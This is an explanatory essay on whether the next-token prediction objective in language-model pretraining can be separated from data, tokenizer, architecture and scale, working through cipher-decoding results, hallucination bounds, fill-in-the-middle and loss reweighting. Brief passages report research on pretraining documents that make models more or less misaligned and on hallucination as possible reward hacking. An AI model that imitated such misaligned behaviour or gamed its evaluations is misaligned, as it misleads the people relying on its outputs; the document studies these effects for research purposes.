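# Whether the Pretraining Objective Can Be Separated from Data, Architecture and Scale

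## The parts of a training run and the claim to be judged

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to pieces of text. In the first and longest phase of building one, pretraining, developers repeatedly adjust the network so that it gets better at predicting the text in a very large collection (web pages, books, computer code). The pretraining objective is the quantity they minimise. For most major models it measures how badly the network predicts the next token (a word or a fragment of one), so people usually call it next-token prediction. In the later phase, post-training, developers adjust the pretrained network on dialogues and graded tasks until it works as an assistant. Post-training matters below only where it hides or erases an effect of pretraining.

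Researchers who notice a model doing something odd tend to say where the behaviour comes from, and they use that explanation to predict whether future models will show it. They expect it to appear in future models if they attribute it to next-token prediction, but think it may not if they attribute it to a particular way of building a model.

In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), McCoy, Yao and colleagues argued that training a model to predict the next word has a lasting effect on its behaviour. (Autoregression means predicting a sequence one token at a time, each from the tokens before it.) They asked OpenAI's GPT-4 to decode messages in a shift cipher, which replaces every letter with the one a fixed number of places along the alphabet. GPT-4 got 51% right when the answer was a likely English sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely string of words, although the procedure is the same in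 both cases. They attributed the gap to next-word prediction, because a system built to estimate probabilities will lean towards probable text even where only one answer is correct. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), the same group tested o1, a model that OpenAI had trained further to reason. Its accuracy was higher but still depended on the probability of the answer, ranging from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable.

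So the forecast came true, at least for one successor. In another of the 2023 results, GPT-4 decoded a shift of 13 places much better than a shift of 2. The explanation was that the 13-place cipher, which people use online to hide spoilers, is about 60 times more common in Internet text. A network trained with the same objective on text where 2-place ciphers were more common would presumably show the reverse preference. It is therefore unclear whether the root of the finding (the part of training, or combination of parts, that it depends on) is next-word prediction or the Internet text. McCoy and colleagues describe the problem a model solves as next-word prediction over Internet text, and they treat the training task, the training distribution and the architecture as distinct factors. When people repeat the claim in its short version, they tend to leave out the Internet text.

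People who plan alignment research, the work of getting AI systems to behave as their developers intend, have to rely on such forecasts because they can only study existing models but want their results to hold for future ones. The root of a problem also affects which remedies are worth trying. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that pretraining would lead models to generate falsehoods even if every statement in the training text were true. If they are right, cleaning the data would not be enough to eliminate the problem.

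Other findings clearly come from the data, and these can be fragile. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that adding synthetic documents about well-behaved AI to the pretraining text cut a model's misalignment score from 45% to 9%, and that the effects of such documents shrank but persisted through post-training. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes an attempt to get similar effects by adding documents in midtraining, a phase between pretraining and post-training. Documents about misaligned AI made the model behave worse in situations close to those in the documents, but the effects tended to disappear after post-training for reasoning. The two studies differ in more than one respect, so it is not yet known which difference mattered.

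Some plans rest on a bigger claim of this type. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that pretraining teaches a network to simulate many characters and that post-training mostly selects and refines one of them, the assistant. They therefore advise putting admirable AI characters into the training text, and they hope that auditors will keep finding familiar, human-like concepts inside the network. They also say that this account could become less accurate as post-training grows, though they had not noticed this happening during 2025.

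### One sentence through one run

Suppose the training data contains the sentence "The capital of Denmark is Copenhagen." Jason Wei's blog post *Six intuitions about large language models* uses the words "The capital of Denmark is" to show how predicting the next word can lead a network to learn a fact about the world.

A tokenizer, the procedure that cuts text into the units a model reads and predicts, turns the sentence into seven tokens, one for each of the six words and one for the full stop. Another tokenizer might cut it differently. *Motif 3* (2026) presents a language model with a purpose-built tokenizer whose tokens can span several words. The model's training text comes to 12.5 trillion tokens with this tokenizer, and would come to more than 15 trillion with any of the others tested. Models with different tokenizers therefore predict different units when they predict "the next token".

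The network takes in the tokens and returns, at each position, a probability for every entry in its vocabulary. These probabilities depend on the network's parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts, and on its architecture, which is the set of operations it performs and how they connect. Most current models are Transformers, in which each position can draw directly on all the earlier ones. LSTMs, an older design, and state-space models, a newer one, instead carry forward a running summary of fixed size. During pretraining the network always works from the true earlier tokens rather than its own predictions, so, as *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) explains, a Transformer can make all its predictions for a passage in parallel.

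A half-trained network might assign the following invented probabilities to what actually came next. "The" is only context, which leaves six predictions.

| Token to predict | Probability | Minus natural log of the probability |
|---|---|---|
| capital | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| of | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| Denmark | 0.005 | 5.30 |
| is | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Copenhagen | 0.25 | 1.39 |
| . | 0.50 | 0.69 |

The right-hand column holds the penalties. A probability of 1 would cost nothing, and the penalty grows without limit as the probability falls towards zero. Their average is the log loss, also called cross-entropy:

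L(θ) = −(1/K) Σₖ log p(xₖ | all tokens before xₖ; θ)

Here θ is the set of weights, xₖ is the k-th token to predict and K is the number of predictions. The loss for the Denmark sentence is 12.90 / 6, or about 2.15, which is roughly the uncertainty of a choice among eight or nine equally likely tokens. *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (2026) gives the same objective as a sum over the whole training collection. When the collection and tokenizer are fixed, dividing that sum by the number of tokens doesn't change which weights give the lowest loss.

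The tokenizer affects the average penalty per prediction. If "capital of" were a single token and the network gave it the same joint probability of 0.008, the total penalty would stay at 12.90. The average would rise to 2.58 because there would be five predictions instead of six, even though the network would be no worse at predicting the sentence.

The next step is to update the weights. The network computes a raw score for each vocabulary entry before it produces probabilities, and calculus gives the slope for each score, which is how fast the loss changes as that score changes. For the correct token, the slope is its probability minus one, so −0.75 for "Copenhagen". For any other token, it is that token's probability, perhaps +0.05 for "London". Lowering the loss therefore means raising the score of "Copenhagen" a lot and lowering that of "London" slightly. The chain rule uses these slopes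 to compute a slope for every weight in the network, and the optimizer uses those to change the weights by a small amount. The simplest optimizer subtracts a fixed multiple of each slope. Real runs mostly use a more elaborate optimizer, and they average the slopes over far more than one sentence. Each step in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) covers 960 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or about two million tokens.

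Karpathy's *microgpt* fits this whole procedure into 200 lines of Python, with a set of documents, a tokenizer, code for computing the slopes, a small network, an optimizer and the loops that run them. The toy model differs from a commercial one mostly in efficiency and scale, where scale means the number of parameters, the amount of training data and the computation used. *Words as Difference Makers* (2026) describes the loss as depending on these three quantities in an almost law-like way.

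The recipe is everything in the training run except the objective: data, tokenizer, architecture, optimizer and scale. *Data Darwinism Part I* (2026) gives a fairly complete one. The main model has 3 billion parameters, the architecture of Qwen2.5 (an openly available model family) and a tokenizer with 151,643 entries. The optimizer is AdamW, which adapts the size of each weight's step to its recent slopes. The text is 80.2% web pages from the Common Crawl archive, 11.2% code and 8.5% mathematics. One version of the model was trained on 930 billion tokens and another on 4 trillion. The paper describes a related 7-billion-parameter model as following an identical recipe, so it doesn't count size as part of the recipe. Under the broader definition used here, the two models have different recipes because they differ in scale.

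The data and the tokenizer enter the formula through xₖ. Researchers usually treat the text as a sample from a probability distribution, called the training distribution. The loss is then an expected value over that distribution, so it has no definite value until the distribution is specified. The architecture enters through p, because it determines which probabilities the weights can express. The optimizer doesn't appear in the formula, but it helps determine which of many possible settings of the weights the run ends up with.

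### What "separate" can mean

People who say that the objective can or cannot be separated from the rest of training may be addressing any of three questions: whether it can be defined without mentioning the other parts, whether it can be changed while they stay fixed, or whether a definite share of some result can be credited to it. These questions are easy to confuse, and a yes to one does not imply a yes to the next.

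A farmer encloses a rectangular field, 30 metres long and 20 wide, with 100 metres of fence. The field's length can be defined without mentioning its width, but if the farmer must use exactly 100 metres of fence, changing one changes the other. Increasing the length to 35 metres reduces the width to 15. With ten more metres of fence, the farmer can increase the length to 35 metres and keep the width at 20. The area then rises from 600 to 700 square metres, and the extra 100 can fairly be attributed to the extra length. But the original 600 square metres can't be divided into a part due to length and a part due to width. Even the increase of 100 depends on the width, since the same five metres would have added 200 square metres to a field 40 metres wide. Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning that the effect of changing one thing depends on the setting of another. Some results can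 be divided into shares. Of the original 100 metres of fence, 60 run along the length and 40 along the width, because the amount of fence is a sum, while the area is a product.

The log loss seems definable in the same way as length. We can write the formula above without choosing a language or a network, as long as we leave the places for them blank.

*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* notes that next-token prediction and the decoder-only Transformer (the variant in which each position can use only earlier ones) have both stayed remarkably constant across most major models, so comparing those models reveals little about the effect of the objective. Researchers can vary the objective in laboratory experiments. *Predictive and feedback signals differently shape the formation of language representations* (2026) describes three small networks with identical architectures and settings. One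 learned an artificial language by next-token prediction, one by judging whether sequences were correct, and one by both. This is about as clean as such a comparison gets, but some of the data still had to change with the objective, because learning to judge correctness requires labels that next-token prediction doesn't use.

In the same experiment, the second-layer activity of the network with both objectives correlated at 0.543 with that of the judging network and at 0.272 with that of the next-token network. These figures measure resemblance. They don't establish that feedback contributed twice as much as prediction, because nothing in the design guarantees that the two influences are additive.

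### The basic objection

Developers have minimised the same loss on English, computer code and DNA. *A Survey on Pretrained Language Models for Neural Code Intelligence* (2022) describes the models of code, and *Genomic Next-Token Predictors are In-Context Learners* (Breslow, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) compares a model of DNA with language models. Depending on its training data, a model may continue an essay or a genome. If next-token prediction is common to all of these models, it can't by itself explain what any one of them does in particular. This is a reason to doubt the everyday claim that a behaviour "comes from next-token prediction", which seems to fit every outcome.

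*Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) uses a single experiment to make a similar point against critics who sometimes dismiss patterns in a model's answers because the model merely predicts tokens. The paper argues that this describes a mechanism without explaining the finding, because nobody could have deduced from it why the pattern had its particular shape or why three models with different training diverged.

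The objection is strong against specific claims and weaker against general ones. The same loss produces different models on different data, but all of them may still share something, and a defender of the everyday claim can narrow it to what they share. One candidate comes from Kalai and colleagues, whose analysis covers any model fitted to a distribution of text, whether or not it predicts one word at a time and whether or not it is a Transformer. They conclude that such models will produce some errors wherever valid statements are hard to tell from invalid ones. For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, they expect a pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The argument for this bound is general, but its value depends on the training text, and it would be zero if every birthday appeared several times.

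## Working out what the objective implies on its own

A short calculation shows which part of the log loss, like the value of the birthday bound, comes from the text alone.

### Entropy plus divergence

The earlier formula used p for the network's probabilities. From here on, q(x) is the probability the network gives to a text x, and p(x) is the probability of that text under the training distribution. The expected log loss is

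L(q) = Σₓ p(x) · (−log q(x))

Adding and subtracting log p(x) inside the sum leaves its value alone but splits it in two:

L(q) = Σₓ p(x) · (−log p(x)) + Σₓ p(x) · log(p(x)/q(x))

The first sum is the entropy of the data, H(p). It doesn't contain q, so training can't change it. It measures how unpredictable the text is even to someone who knows the true probabilities. The second sum is the divergence of the model from the data, D(p‖q), which is the extra loss from using q in place of p.

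The divergence is never negative. The proof uses only the fact that log t ≤ t − 1, with equality only at t = 1. Substituting t = q(x)/p(x), multiplying by p(x) and summing over all texts with p(x) > 0 gives −D(p‖q) ≤ Σ q(x) − Σ p(x). The q's add up to at most 1 and the p's to exactly 1, so the right-hand side is at most zero. The divergence is zero only if q(x) = p(x) for every text.

The best possible model is the training distribution p itself, and its loss is the entropy H(p). On its own, the objective only requires the model to match the data, without specifying what the data is.

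The probability of a text is the product of its next-token probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum with one term for each prediction. The objective weights each context (the text before a prediction) by how often it occurs in the training text, so a context that never occurs has a weight of zero.

### Two corpora with opposite answers

Suppose that in one corpus "The sky is" continues with "blue" in 9 of 10 cases and with "grey" in the other. In a second corpus, the proportions are reversed. The table gives the loss on this prediction for four networks, in nats (the unit used with natural logarithms).

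| Network's probability for "blue" | Loss on the first corpus | Loss on the second corpus |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.470 | 4.146 |
| 0.9 | 0.325 | 2.083 |
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 0.1 | 2.083 | 0.325 |

The best network for the first corpus predicts "blue" and the best one for the second predicts "grey", yet both have a loss of 0.325, which is the entropy of a nine-to-one split whichever word is more common. The loss alone therefore doesn't show which word a network has learned to predict. The minimum loss also depends on the data. In a corpus split evenly between the two words, no network could get below 0.693.

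In both corpora, the best prediction equals the frequency in the text. Overconfidence raises the loss even when it favours the right word, as the first row shows, and a network that gave the rarer word a probability of zero would have an infinite loss. So a network with a low loss has to give some probability to everything that occurs. The actual colour of the sky matters only through what people wrote about it.

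These conclusions concern a perfect match. Actual training falls short of one, and the objective doesn't settle what happens then.

One reason is that data are finite. Developers train on a sample, and ten sentences with nine "blue"s could easily come from a distribution in which the true share is 80%, which would produce exactly nine about 27% of the time. The model with the lowest loss on the sample copies the sample's own frequencies. For whole documents, that model would reproduce training documents at random and give every other document a probability of zero, so its loss on new text would be infinite. Real networks do something more useful partly because of inductive bias, the tendency of the architecture and optimizer to favor some solutions over others.

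The network may also be unable to express the right probabilities. Kalai and colleagues use the example of a trigram model, an older design that predicts each word from the previous two. "She lost it and was completely out of" should end with "her mind", and the same sentence about a man with "his mind". A trigram model uses only "out of" to predict the next word, so it gives "her" and "his" the same probabilities in both sentences. Kalai and colleagues prove that if the two sentences are equally common, the model will get at least half of its endings wrong. The log loss still determines which of the probabilities the model can express are best. If the sentences about men were three times as common, the trigram model with the lowest log loss would give "his" a probability of 0.75.

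Finally, the objective does not determine a network's outputs on inputs that never occur in training. These inputs contribute nothing to the expected loss, so two networks can match the data perfectly and still give different outputs on every one of them.

### The argument from Bayes' rule

McCoy and colleagues had a reason to expect that GPT-4 would decode likely sentences better than unlikely ones, and they worked it out before presenting the 51% and 13% figures. It starts from Bayes' rule. For a given input, the probability of an output is proportional to the product of two factors:

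P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) · P(output)

The first factor measures how well the output accounts for the input. The second measures how common the output is as a piece of text, regardless of the input. The rule is a theorem of probability, so it holds however a network is trained. The objective matters because a network with a low log loss must approximate the probability of the output given the input. The data determine how common each output is.

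If several outputs fit the input, even a perfect model gives the more common ones an advantage. But only one sentence fits an enciphered message, so all other sentences have zero probability given the input, however common they are. A model that matched a distribution of correctly decoded messages would decode rare sentences as reliably as common ones. So a model that fully minimized the objective would not be sensitive to probability in the case McCoy and colleagues tested.

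McCoy and colleagues recognise this and add the premise that a network is unlikely to have estimated the first factor perfectly. Wrong outputs will therefore keep some probability, and the second factor can then determine which output is most probable. This premise is about the limits of the model and its training.

One example from their test sentences is "Well, if they don't code, so be it", which would be likelier with "come" in place of "code". Suppose, as an invented figure, that "come" is 50 times more common in this position.

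| Case | First factor for "code" and "come" | How much commoner "come" is | Resulting probability of "code" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect estimation | 1 and 0 | 50 times | 100% |
| Imperfect estimation | 0.9 and 0.05 | 50 times | 26% |
| Imperfect estimation, different text | 0.9 and 0.05 | Equally common | 95% |

Either better estimation or training text with different word frequencies removes the error. The argument does not require the network to compute the two factors separately. McCoy and colleagues say that they are analysing the problem a model has to solve and make no claim about how the model solves it.

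For the main experiment, they took 100 sentences from a news site. They made a less probable set by having another language model replace some words with unlikely but grammatical ones, and an even less probable set by shuffling the words of those sentences. They checked that the enciphered inputs were about equally probable in all three sets, so the difference probably comes from the output.

A second test concerned the errors themselves. One word in each news sentence was changed to a similar but implausible one, and the models were asked to decode the encoded sentence. GPT-4 and its predecessor GPT-3.5 produced the more plausible original more often than the correct answer, for example "a bridge of their own" where the message ended in "owl". This is stronger evidence than a difference in accuracy, because unlikely sentences might be harder for many reasons, few of which would push the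 errors towards one particular word.

Evidence also supports the premise about imperfect estimation. GPT-4's answers were on average 3.4 single-letter edits away from the correct text for the common 13-place cipher, and 68.4 for the rare 10-place cipher. Some of the answers for the rare cipher were famous lines, including the start of Hamlet's soliloquy. As the argument predicts, the commonness of the output had the most influence where the network had learned the procedure least well.

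The size of the effect varied widely between tasks. When reversing the order of words, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97% on the most probable outputs to 53% on the least probable. When forming acronyms, it fell only from 76% to 67%. Neither Bayes' rule nor the log loss determines how large the effect is on each task.

Accuracy depends on how common the task is, as well as how common the answer is. GPT-4 sorted words correctly 80% of the time in alphabetical order but only 32% in reverse alphabetical order, which is mentioned about 150 times less often in a large web corpus. For numbers, ascending and descending order are mentioned about equally often, and GPT-4's accuracy was 82% and 80%, respectively. The network and training objective were the same for both words and numbers, so this comparison shows the role of the data most clearly.

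These comparisons use public web text as a stand-in for GPT-4's training data, which OpenAI has not released. GPT-4's performance doesn't always follow the frequencies in that text. For example, it did better at shifts of 1 and 3 places than at 13, although 13 is by far the most common in the public corpus. McCoy and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's training text may have had a different mix of documents. They also leave post-training out of their analysis because they conjecture that the much longer pretraining phase shaped GPT-4 more.

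They claim that some inputs are harder than others for these models, at least while the models still make errors. By their own argument, this difference should shrink as estimation improves, so the later tests on reasoning models matter for any forecast.

### The argument from classification

Kalai and colleagues face a similar difficulty. The revised version of their work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), states that a perfect predictor trained on infinite error-free data would not generate falsehoods. Something besides the objective must therefore produce the errors.

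They find it by comparing the task of producing text with the easier-looking one of judging it. Take all the plausible texts and divide them into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors. Now build a test in which half the items come from the training distribution and half are errors picked at random, and the task is to say which are valid. Any language model can take this test. It counts as answering "valid" when it gives a text a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and "invalid" otherwise. If err is the share of falsehoods in the model's own output and err_iiv its error rate on the test (the letters stand for "is it valid"), then

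err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, a mismatch between probabilities and frequencies. The texts to which the model gives a probability above 1/|E| make up some share of its output and some share of the training distribution, and δ is the gap between the two shares.

The proof treats the two kinds of test mistake separately. An error that the model wrongly accepts makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model generates it with a probability above 1/|E|, so its share of the output is at least twice its share of the test. Valid texts that the model wrongly rejects make up some share of the training distribution, and a calibrated model must put about the same share of its output below the 1/|E| threshold. Valid texts can make up at most |V|/|E| of that output, because each has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so the rest must be errors.

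The inequality is nearly tight for a single unknown birthday, which has one right date and 364 wrong ones (ignoring leap years). A model with no information gives each date a probability of 1/365, which is below the threshold of 1/364, so it rejects every date and gets half the test wrong. The inequality then implies a falsehood rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.73%. The actual rate is 364/365, which also rounds to 99.73%.

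The inequality holds for any assignment of probabilities to texts, so it does not depend on the log loss. The objective is needed to explain why δ should be small. A model that always replies "I don't know" makes no errors, yet it satisfies the inequality. If 30% of the replies in the training text are "I don't know", that model has a δ of 0.7, which cancels the rest of the bound. Its log loss would be infinite, because it gives no probability to the answers in the other 70%. More generally, if δ is not zero, multiplying the probabilities of all the accepted texts by a common factor, then rescaling all probabilities to add up to 1, would lower the loss. Training that has reached a minimum should therefore leave δ small, provided that the network can make such an adjustment. This fits OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which found that it was well calibrated after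 pretraining and less so after post-training.

| Step in the argument | What it uses |
|---|---|
| The training text contains no errors | An assumption about the data, which makes the result stronger |
| The inequality | Mathematics alone |
| δ is small | The objective, a flexible enough network and an optimizer that gets close to a minimum |
| There are far more possible errors than valid answers | The kind of question: true of dates, untrue of yes-or-no questions |
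| The model does badly on the test for one-off facts | The data, and the fact that there is a finite amount |
| The model does badly on the test for other reasons | Limits of the model |

The third row also tacitly assumes that the model generalises beyond its training sample, which minimising the log loss on a finite sample doesn't guarantee. The model that recites training documents makes no errors either, and on the training sample it has both a δ of zero and the lowest possible loss. Its δ is large only when measured against the whole distribution, which includes documents that weren't in the sample.

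#### Facts that appear once

To quantify the fifth row, Kalai and colleagues consider arbitrary facts such as birthdays, where the right answer is random and knowing one person's doesn't help in guessing another's. A model can only repeat the facts it has seen. We can estimate how many it hasn't seen from the sample, using a method that goes back to Alan Turing: the share of observations that occur exactly once approximates the probability that the next observation will be new.

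This share is measured over mentions rather than people. If 50 people's birthdays appear once each and another 50 people's appear nine times each, half of the birthdays appear only once, but they account for just 50 of the 500 mentions, so the rate is 10%. The bound therefore applies when questions come up as often as they do in the training text, where famous people dominate.

The exact theorem also subtracts some correction terms. For birthdays with a one-off rate of 20%, the lower bound on a perfectly calibrated model's error rate is only about 8% with a million training examples, and about 19% with a billion. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated method whose error rate is hardly above the one-off rate, so the objective forces no more errors than that for facts of this kind. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) cites simulations by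 Miao and Kearns in which changing the novelty of the training set changed the hallucination rate as the theory predicts.

Other errors belong in the table's last row. Asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. The related model DeepSeek-R1, which had further training to reason, spelled the word out and counted correctly. Kalai and colleagues attribute the difference to a poor model, and note that the tokenizer splits the word into chunks such as "EEP" and "SEE" that hide its letters. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) similarly argues that teaching a model to abstain when it is unsure won't fix errors caused by a wrong representation of the world.

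#### Not only next-word prediction

Kalai and colleagues' analysis is general because it treats pretraining as density estimation, which means fitting a probability distribution to data by any method. They regard producing one word at a time as no more important, statistically, than the fact that people also speak one word at a time. The mathematics supports this view, because any distribution over whole texts implies a probability for each next word, and the inequality refers only to the distribution over whole texts.

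This makes "hallucination comes from next-token prediction" too narrow, because the same bound would apply to a model that reached the same distribution from the same text by another method. The claim is also too broad, since it leaves out the text, which determines the size of the bound. The 2026 version nonetheless attributes the pressure to "next-word pretraining", although its theorem still covers any language model, so readers will find a different root cause in the abstract than in the theorem.

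Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, ask whether calibration is needed at all. They work in an earlier framework by Kalai and Vempala, which has no prompts and counts a statement as a fact if the source of the training text could have produced it. They define innovation as the probability that a model gives to statements outside its training data, and prove that hallucination requires innovation and that innovation leads to hallucination with high probability. Poor calibration therefore doesn't prevent hallucination unless it also eliminates innovation, and more data alone doesn't prevent it as long as some innovation remains.

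If that is right, the log loss matters less than it seemed to. It is one way to get a model that generates new statements, and any other objective that produced such a model would also lead to the errors. But the result depends on the strong assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true given the training data. This is reasonable for birthdays but not for sums, because someone who has learned addition can tell a true unseen statement from a false one.

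A lower bound also allows for errors with other causes. *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that falsehoods could arise even if the learning problem were solved, because different parts of a network hold different pieces of what it has learned. This is compatible with the inequality, since the error rate can be above zero even when the bound is zero.

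Calibration is a weak property, since a model that gives every text the same probability has a δ of zero. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) simulates a well-calibrated model that is wrong 25% of the time and is poor at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. To reduce its errors to 5% by abstaining, the model would have to withhold 52% of its correct answers. Even when calibration is good, how well a model separates right answers from wrong ones depends on the data and the rest of the recipe.

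The argument's mathematics is more settled than its application in practice. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that Kalai and colleagues name two causes of hallucination, that a model can't retrieve the fact and that evaluations reward it for not abstaining, but don't separate them by experiment. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, tested whether missing facts explain the errors in one kind of question. They gave models the names of two similar scientists and a description that fitted both except for one decisive fact. They also tested knowledge of that fact with two separate questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6, on its low reasoning setting, chose the wrong scientist in 24% of 2,925 questions, and in 61% of those errors it had answered both separate questions correctly. When the prompt included full profiles of the two scientists,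 no model's error rate exceeded 3.4%.

These were post-trained models choosing between two names, so the result doesn't contradict a bound on pretrained models and one-off facts, but it does show that the bound covers only some of what people call hallucination. Hu and colleagues' explanation resembles McCoy's: associations that are frequent in the training text outweigh the evidence in the prompt. Their derivation assumes that the prompt doesn't shift the odds between the two candidates, which is an extreme case of imperfect estimation. The simplest version of the explanation, that models favor the more famous scientist, failed their test. The wrong scientist was the more famous one in 61% of the questions, but every model made fewer errors on those than on the rest. Hu and colleagues conclude that the harmful associations must be more specific, linking a person to a particular award or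 institution, but they couldn't count these associations because they had no access to the training text.

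## Deciding whether a change belongs to the objective or to the data

The log loss only requires a network to match its training distribution, so editing the text changes what the network has to learn without changing the loss. Many methods that researchers call new objectives work this way. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), which introduced the T5 model, lists several "unsupervised objectives" that corrupt a passage in different ways and have the network produce a target such as the missing words. For all of them, the network trains "as usual with maximum likelihood", which is another name for minimising the log loss. Whether these methods change the objective or the data depends on whether "objective" means only the loss or also includes how the inputs and targets are constructed.

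### Moving the middle to the end

A language model trained on ordinary text learns to predict each token from the ones before it, so it gets no practice at filling a gap between two passages. Programmers often need to fill such gaps, for example when adding a line to a finished function. In *Efficient Training of Language Models to Fill in the Middle*, Bavarian, Jun and colleagues (2022) taught ordinary language models this skill by rearranging some of the training documents.

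Take the sentence about Denmark again. A program cuts it at two random points, say into "The capital of", "Denmark" and "is Copenhagen." It moves the middle piece to the end and puts a marker token in front of each piece. Without the markers, the result is:

The capital of / is Copenhagen. / Denmark

The model trains on this text as on any other, with the usual loss on every token of all three pieces. Because "Denmark" now comes after "is Copenhagen.", the model can use the words on both sides of the gap to predict it. "Copenhagen" becomes harder to predict because "Denmark" no longer comes before it. To fill a gap in a new document, a user supplies the text before and after the gap with the same markers, and the model writes the middle until it produces an end marker.

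Bavarian and colleagues trained pairs of models at eight sizes, from 50 million to 6.9 billion parameters. One model in each pair had half of its documents rearranged, and the other had none. They did this once on natural language and once on code, using 100 billion tokens each time. Both models in a pair had about the same loss on ordinary left-to-right text, although one had seen only half of its documents in the normal order. In shorter runs, rearranging up to 90% of the documents did not noticeably worsen ordinary prediction, but rearranging all of them did. Their explanation for the similar loss is that each piece is still text in its normal order, so a rearranged document is much like three short ones.

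Later studies found that training with rearrangement can make models worse at ordinary code writing. *SantaCoder* (2023) reports a small but consistent drop. Gong, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *Structure-Aware Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining for Code*, trained models with a billion parameters, using rearrangement 70% of the time. With random cuts, the model solved 11.6% of the problems in one coding benchmark, against 15.9% for a model trained without rearrangement. That benchmark has only 164 problems, so the gap is seven problems, but a second benchmark also showed a drop, from 34.5% to 31.5%. When most of the cuts followed the grammar of the programming language, the scores were 15.9% and 35.3%, so the drop seems to depend on where the cuts fall.

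The new ability also depends closely on how the text is prepared. Bavarian and colleagues trained one model with 90% of its documents rearranged, always in the order suffix, prefix, middle. It correctly filled 58.6% of single-line gaps when the prompt used that order and 2.3% when it began with the prefix.

Researchers describe this procedure in conflicting ways. *Seed-Coder* (2025) places it "beyond the objective of next-token prediction", while Ding, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Planning-Aware Code Infilling via Horizon-Length Prediction*, call it next-token prediction over a reordered sequence. Gong and colleagues write that their three models differ only in the pretraining objective, but all three minimise the same log loss. They differ in whether and where a program cuts the text.

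### Weights in the loss and proportions in the data

Suppose that a collection is 80% web pages and 20% code, measured in tokens, and its developers want code to count for more. They could multiply the loss on code by 4 and leave the loss on web pages alone. This changes the formula, so it looks like a new objective. If L_web and L_code are the average losses on the two kinds of text, the new total is

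0.8 · 1 · L_web + 0.2 · 4 · L_code = 1.6 · (0.5 · L_web + 0.5 · L_code)

The bracket on the right is the unweighted loss on a collection that is half web pages and half code. The factor of 1.6 is the same for every network, so the same network minimizes both losses. Weights of 0.625 and 2.5 would remove the factor and make the two losses equal.

The same argument works for any set of weights w(x) that are fixed in advance and never negative:

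Σₓ p(x) · w(x) · (−log q(x)) = Z · Σₓ p′(x) · (−log q(x))

Here Z = Σₓ p(x)w(x) and p′(x) = p(x)w(x)/Z. The values of p′ sum to 1, so p′ is a distribution of text, and the best possible model is p′ instead of p. Deleting documents is the special case in which every weight is 0 or 1. *Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients* (An, Ying and Zhu, 2020) gives the two-group version and adds that the gradients used to update the network are also the same on average under resampling and reweighting.

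Some developers use both versions in one project, putting the same weights first in the loss and then in the data. *DoReMi* (2023) describes a method that trains a small model with a loss that weights each kind of text, and adjusts the weights during the run based on how far the model's loss exceeds a reference model's. The method then resamples the dataset in the resulting proportions to train a larger model, as *CausalMix* (2026) explains.

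### Text tagged as good or bad

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) wanted to train models to write less offensive text without removing all such text from the training data, because heavy filtering makes models less capable. Their paper, *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, compares the standard log loss with five alternatives, which it calls objectives.

Conditional training did best overall. A classifier scores every sentence, and a program puts a "good" tag before those that score well enough and a "bad" tag before the rest. The network then minimises the log loss on the tagged text. To generate text, the user prompts it with a "good" tag. Korbak and colleagues tested this with models of 124 million parameters trained on 3.32 billion tokens. The classifier scored 4,096 samples from each model, and the average probability of toxicity was 0.0141 for the standard model and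 0.0011 for the one trained on tagged text.

"Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences" concludes that pretraining should move beyond imitation, but conditional training still teaches the model to imitate text, with "good" or "bad" tags added. A model that matched this text perfectly would write offensive sentences after a "bad" tag as often as they follow that tag in the data. The low toxicity therefore comes partly from the tags in the data and partly from starting generation with the "good" tag.

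Their other methods differ in whether anyone could get the same effect by preparing the text.

| Method | Change to the formula | Can preparing the text replace it? |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Documents with low scores count for nothing | Yes, by deleting them |
| Conditional training | Tags become part of the text | Yes, by inserting them |
| Reward-weighted regression | Each sentence gets a weight that rises with its score | Yes, by repeating sentences |
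| Unlikelihood | In low-scoring sentences, the penalty is −log(1 − p) instead of −log p | No |
| Advantage-weighted regression | The weights also depend on the network's own estimate of the score | No |

Treating reward-weighted regression as a change to the data requires a slightly broader definition of data. A sentence with triple weight must appear three times as a prediction target, while the text before it serves only as context. The equivalent dataset therefore consists of contexts paired with continuations and may not correspond to any collection of whole documents.

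Unlikelihood training pushes down the probability p of the token that occurs. Since 1 − p is the combined probability of all other tokens, the penalty doesn't favour any particular replacement. To imitate it with the log loss, developers would have to sample replacements from the network's own current probabilities and resample after every update, so a fixed training distribution can't reproduce it.

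### Reversed text

Papadopoulos, Wenger and Hongler (2024), in *Arrows of Time for Large Language Models*, trained models to predict the previous token by giving the same kind of model the same passages with the tokens in reverse order. They made this change in the data, although predicting the previous token sounds like a different objective from predicting the next one.

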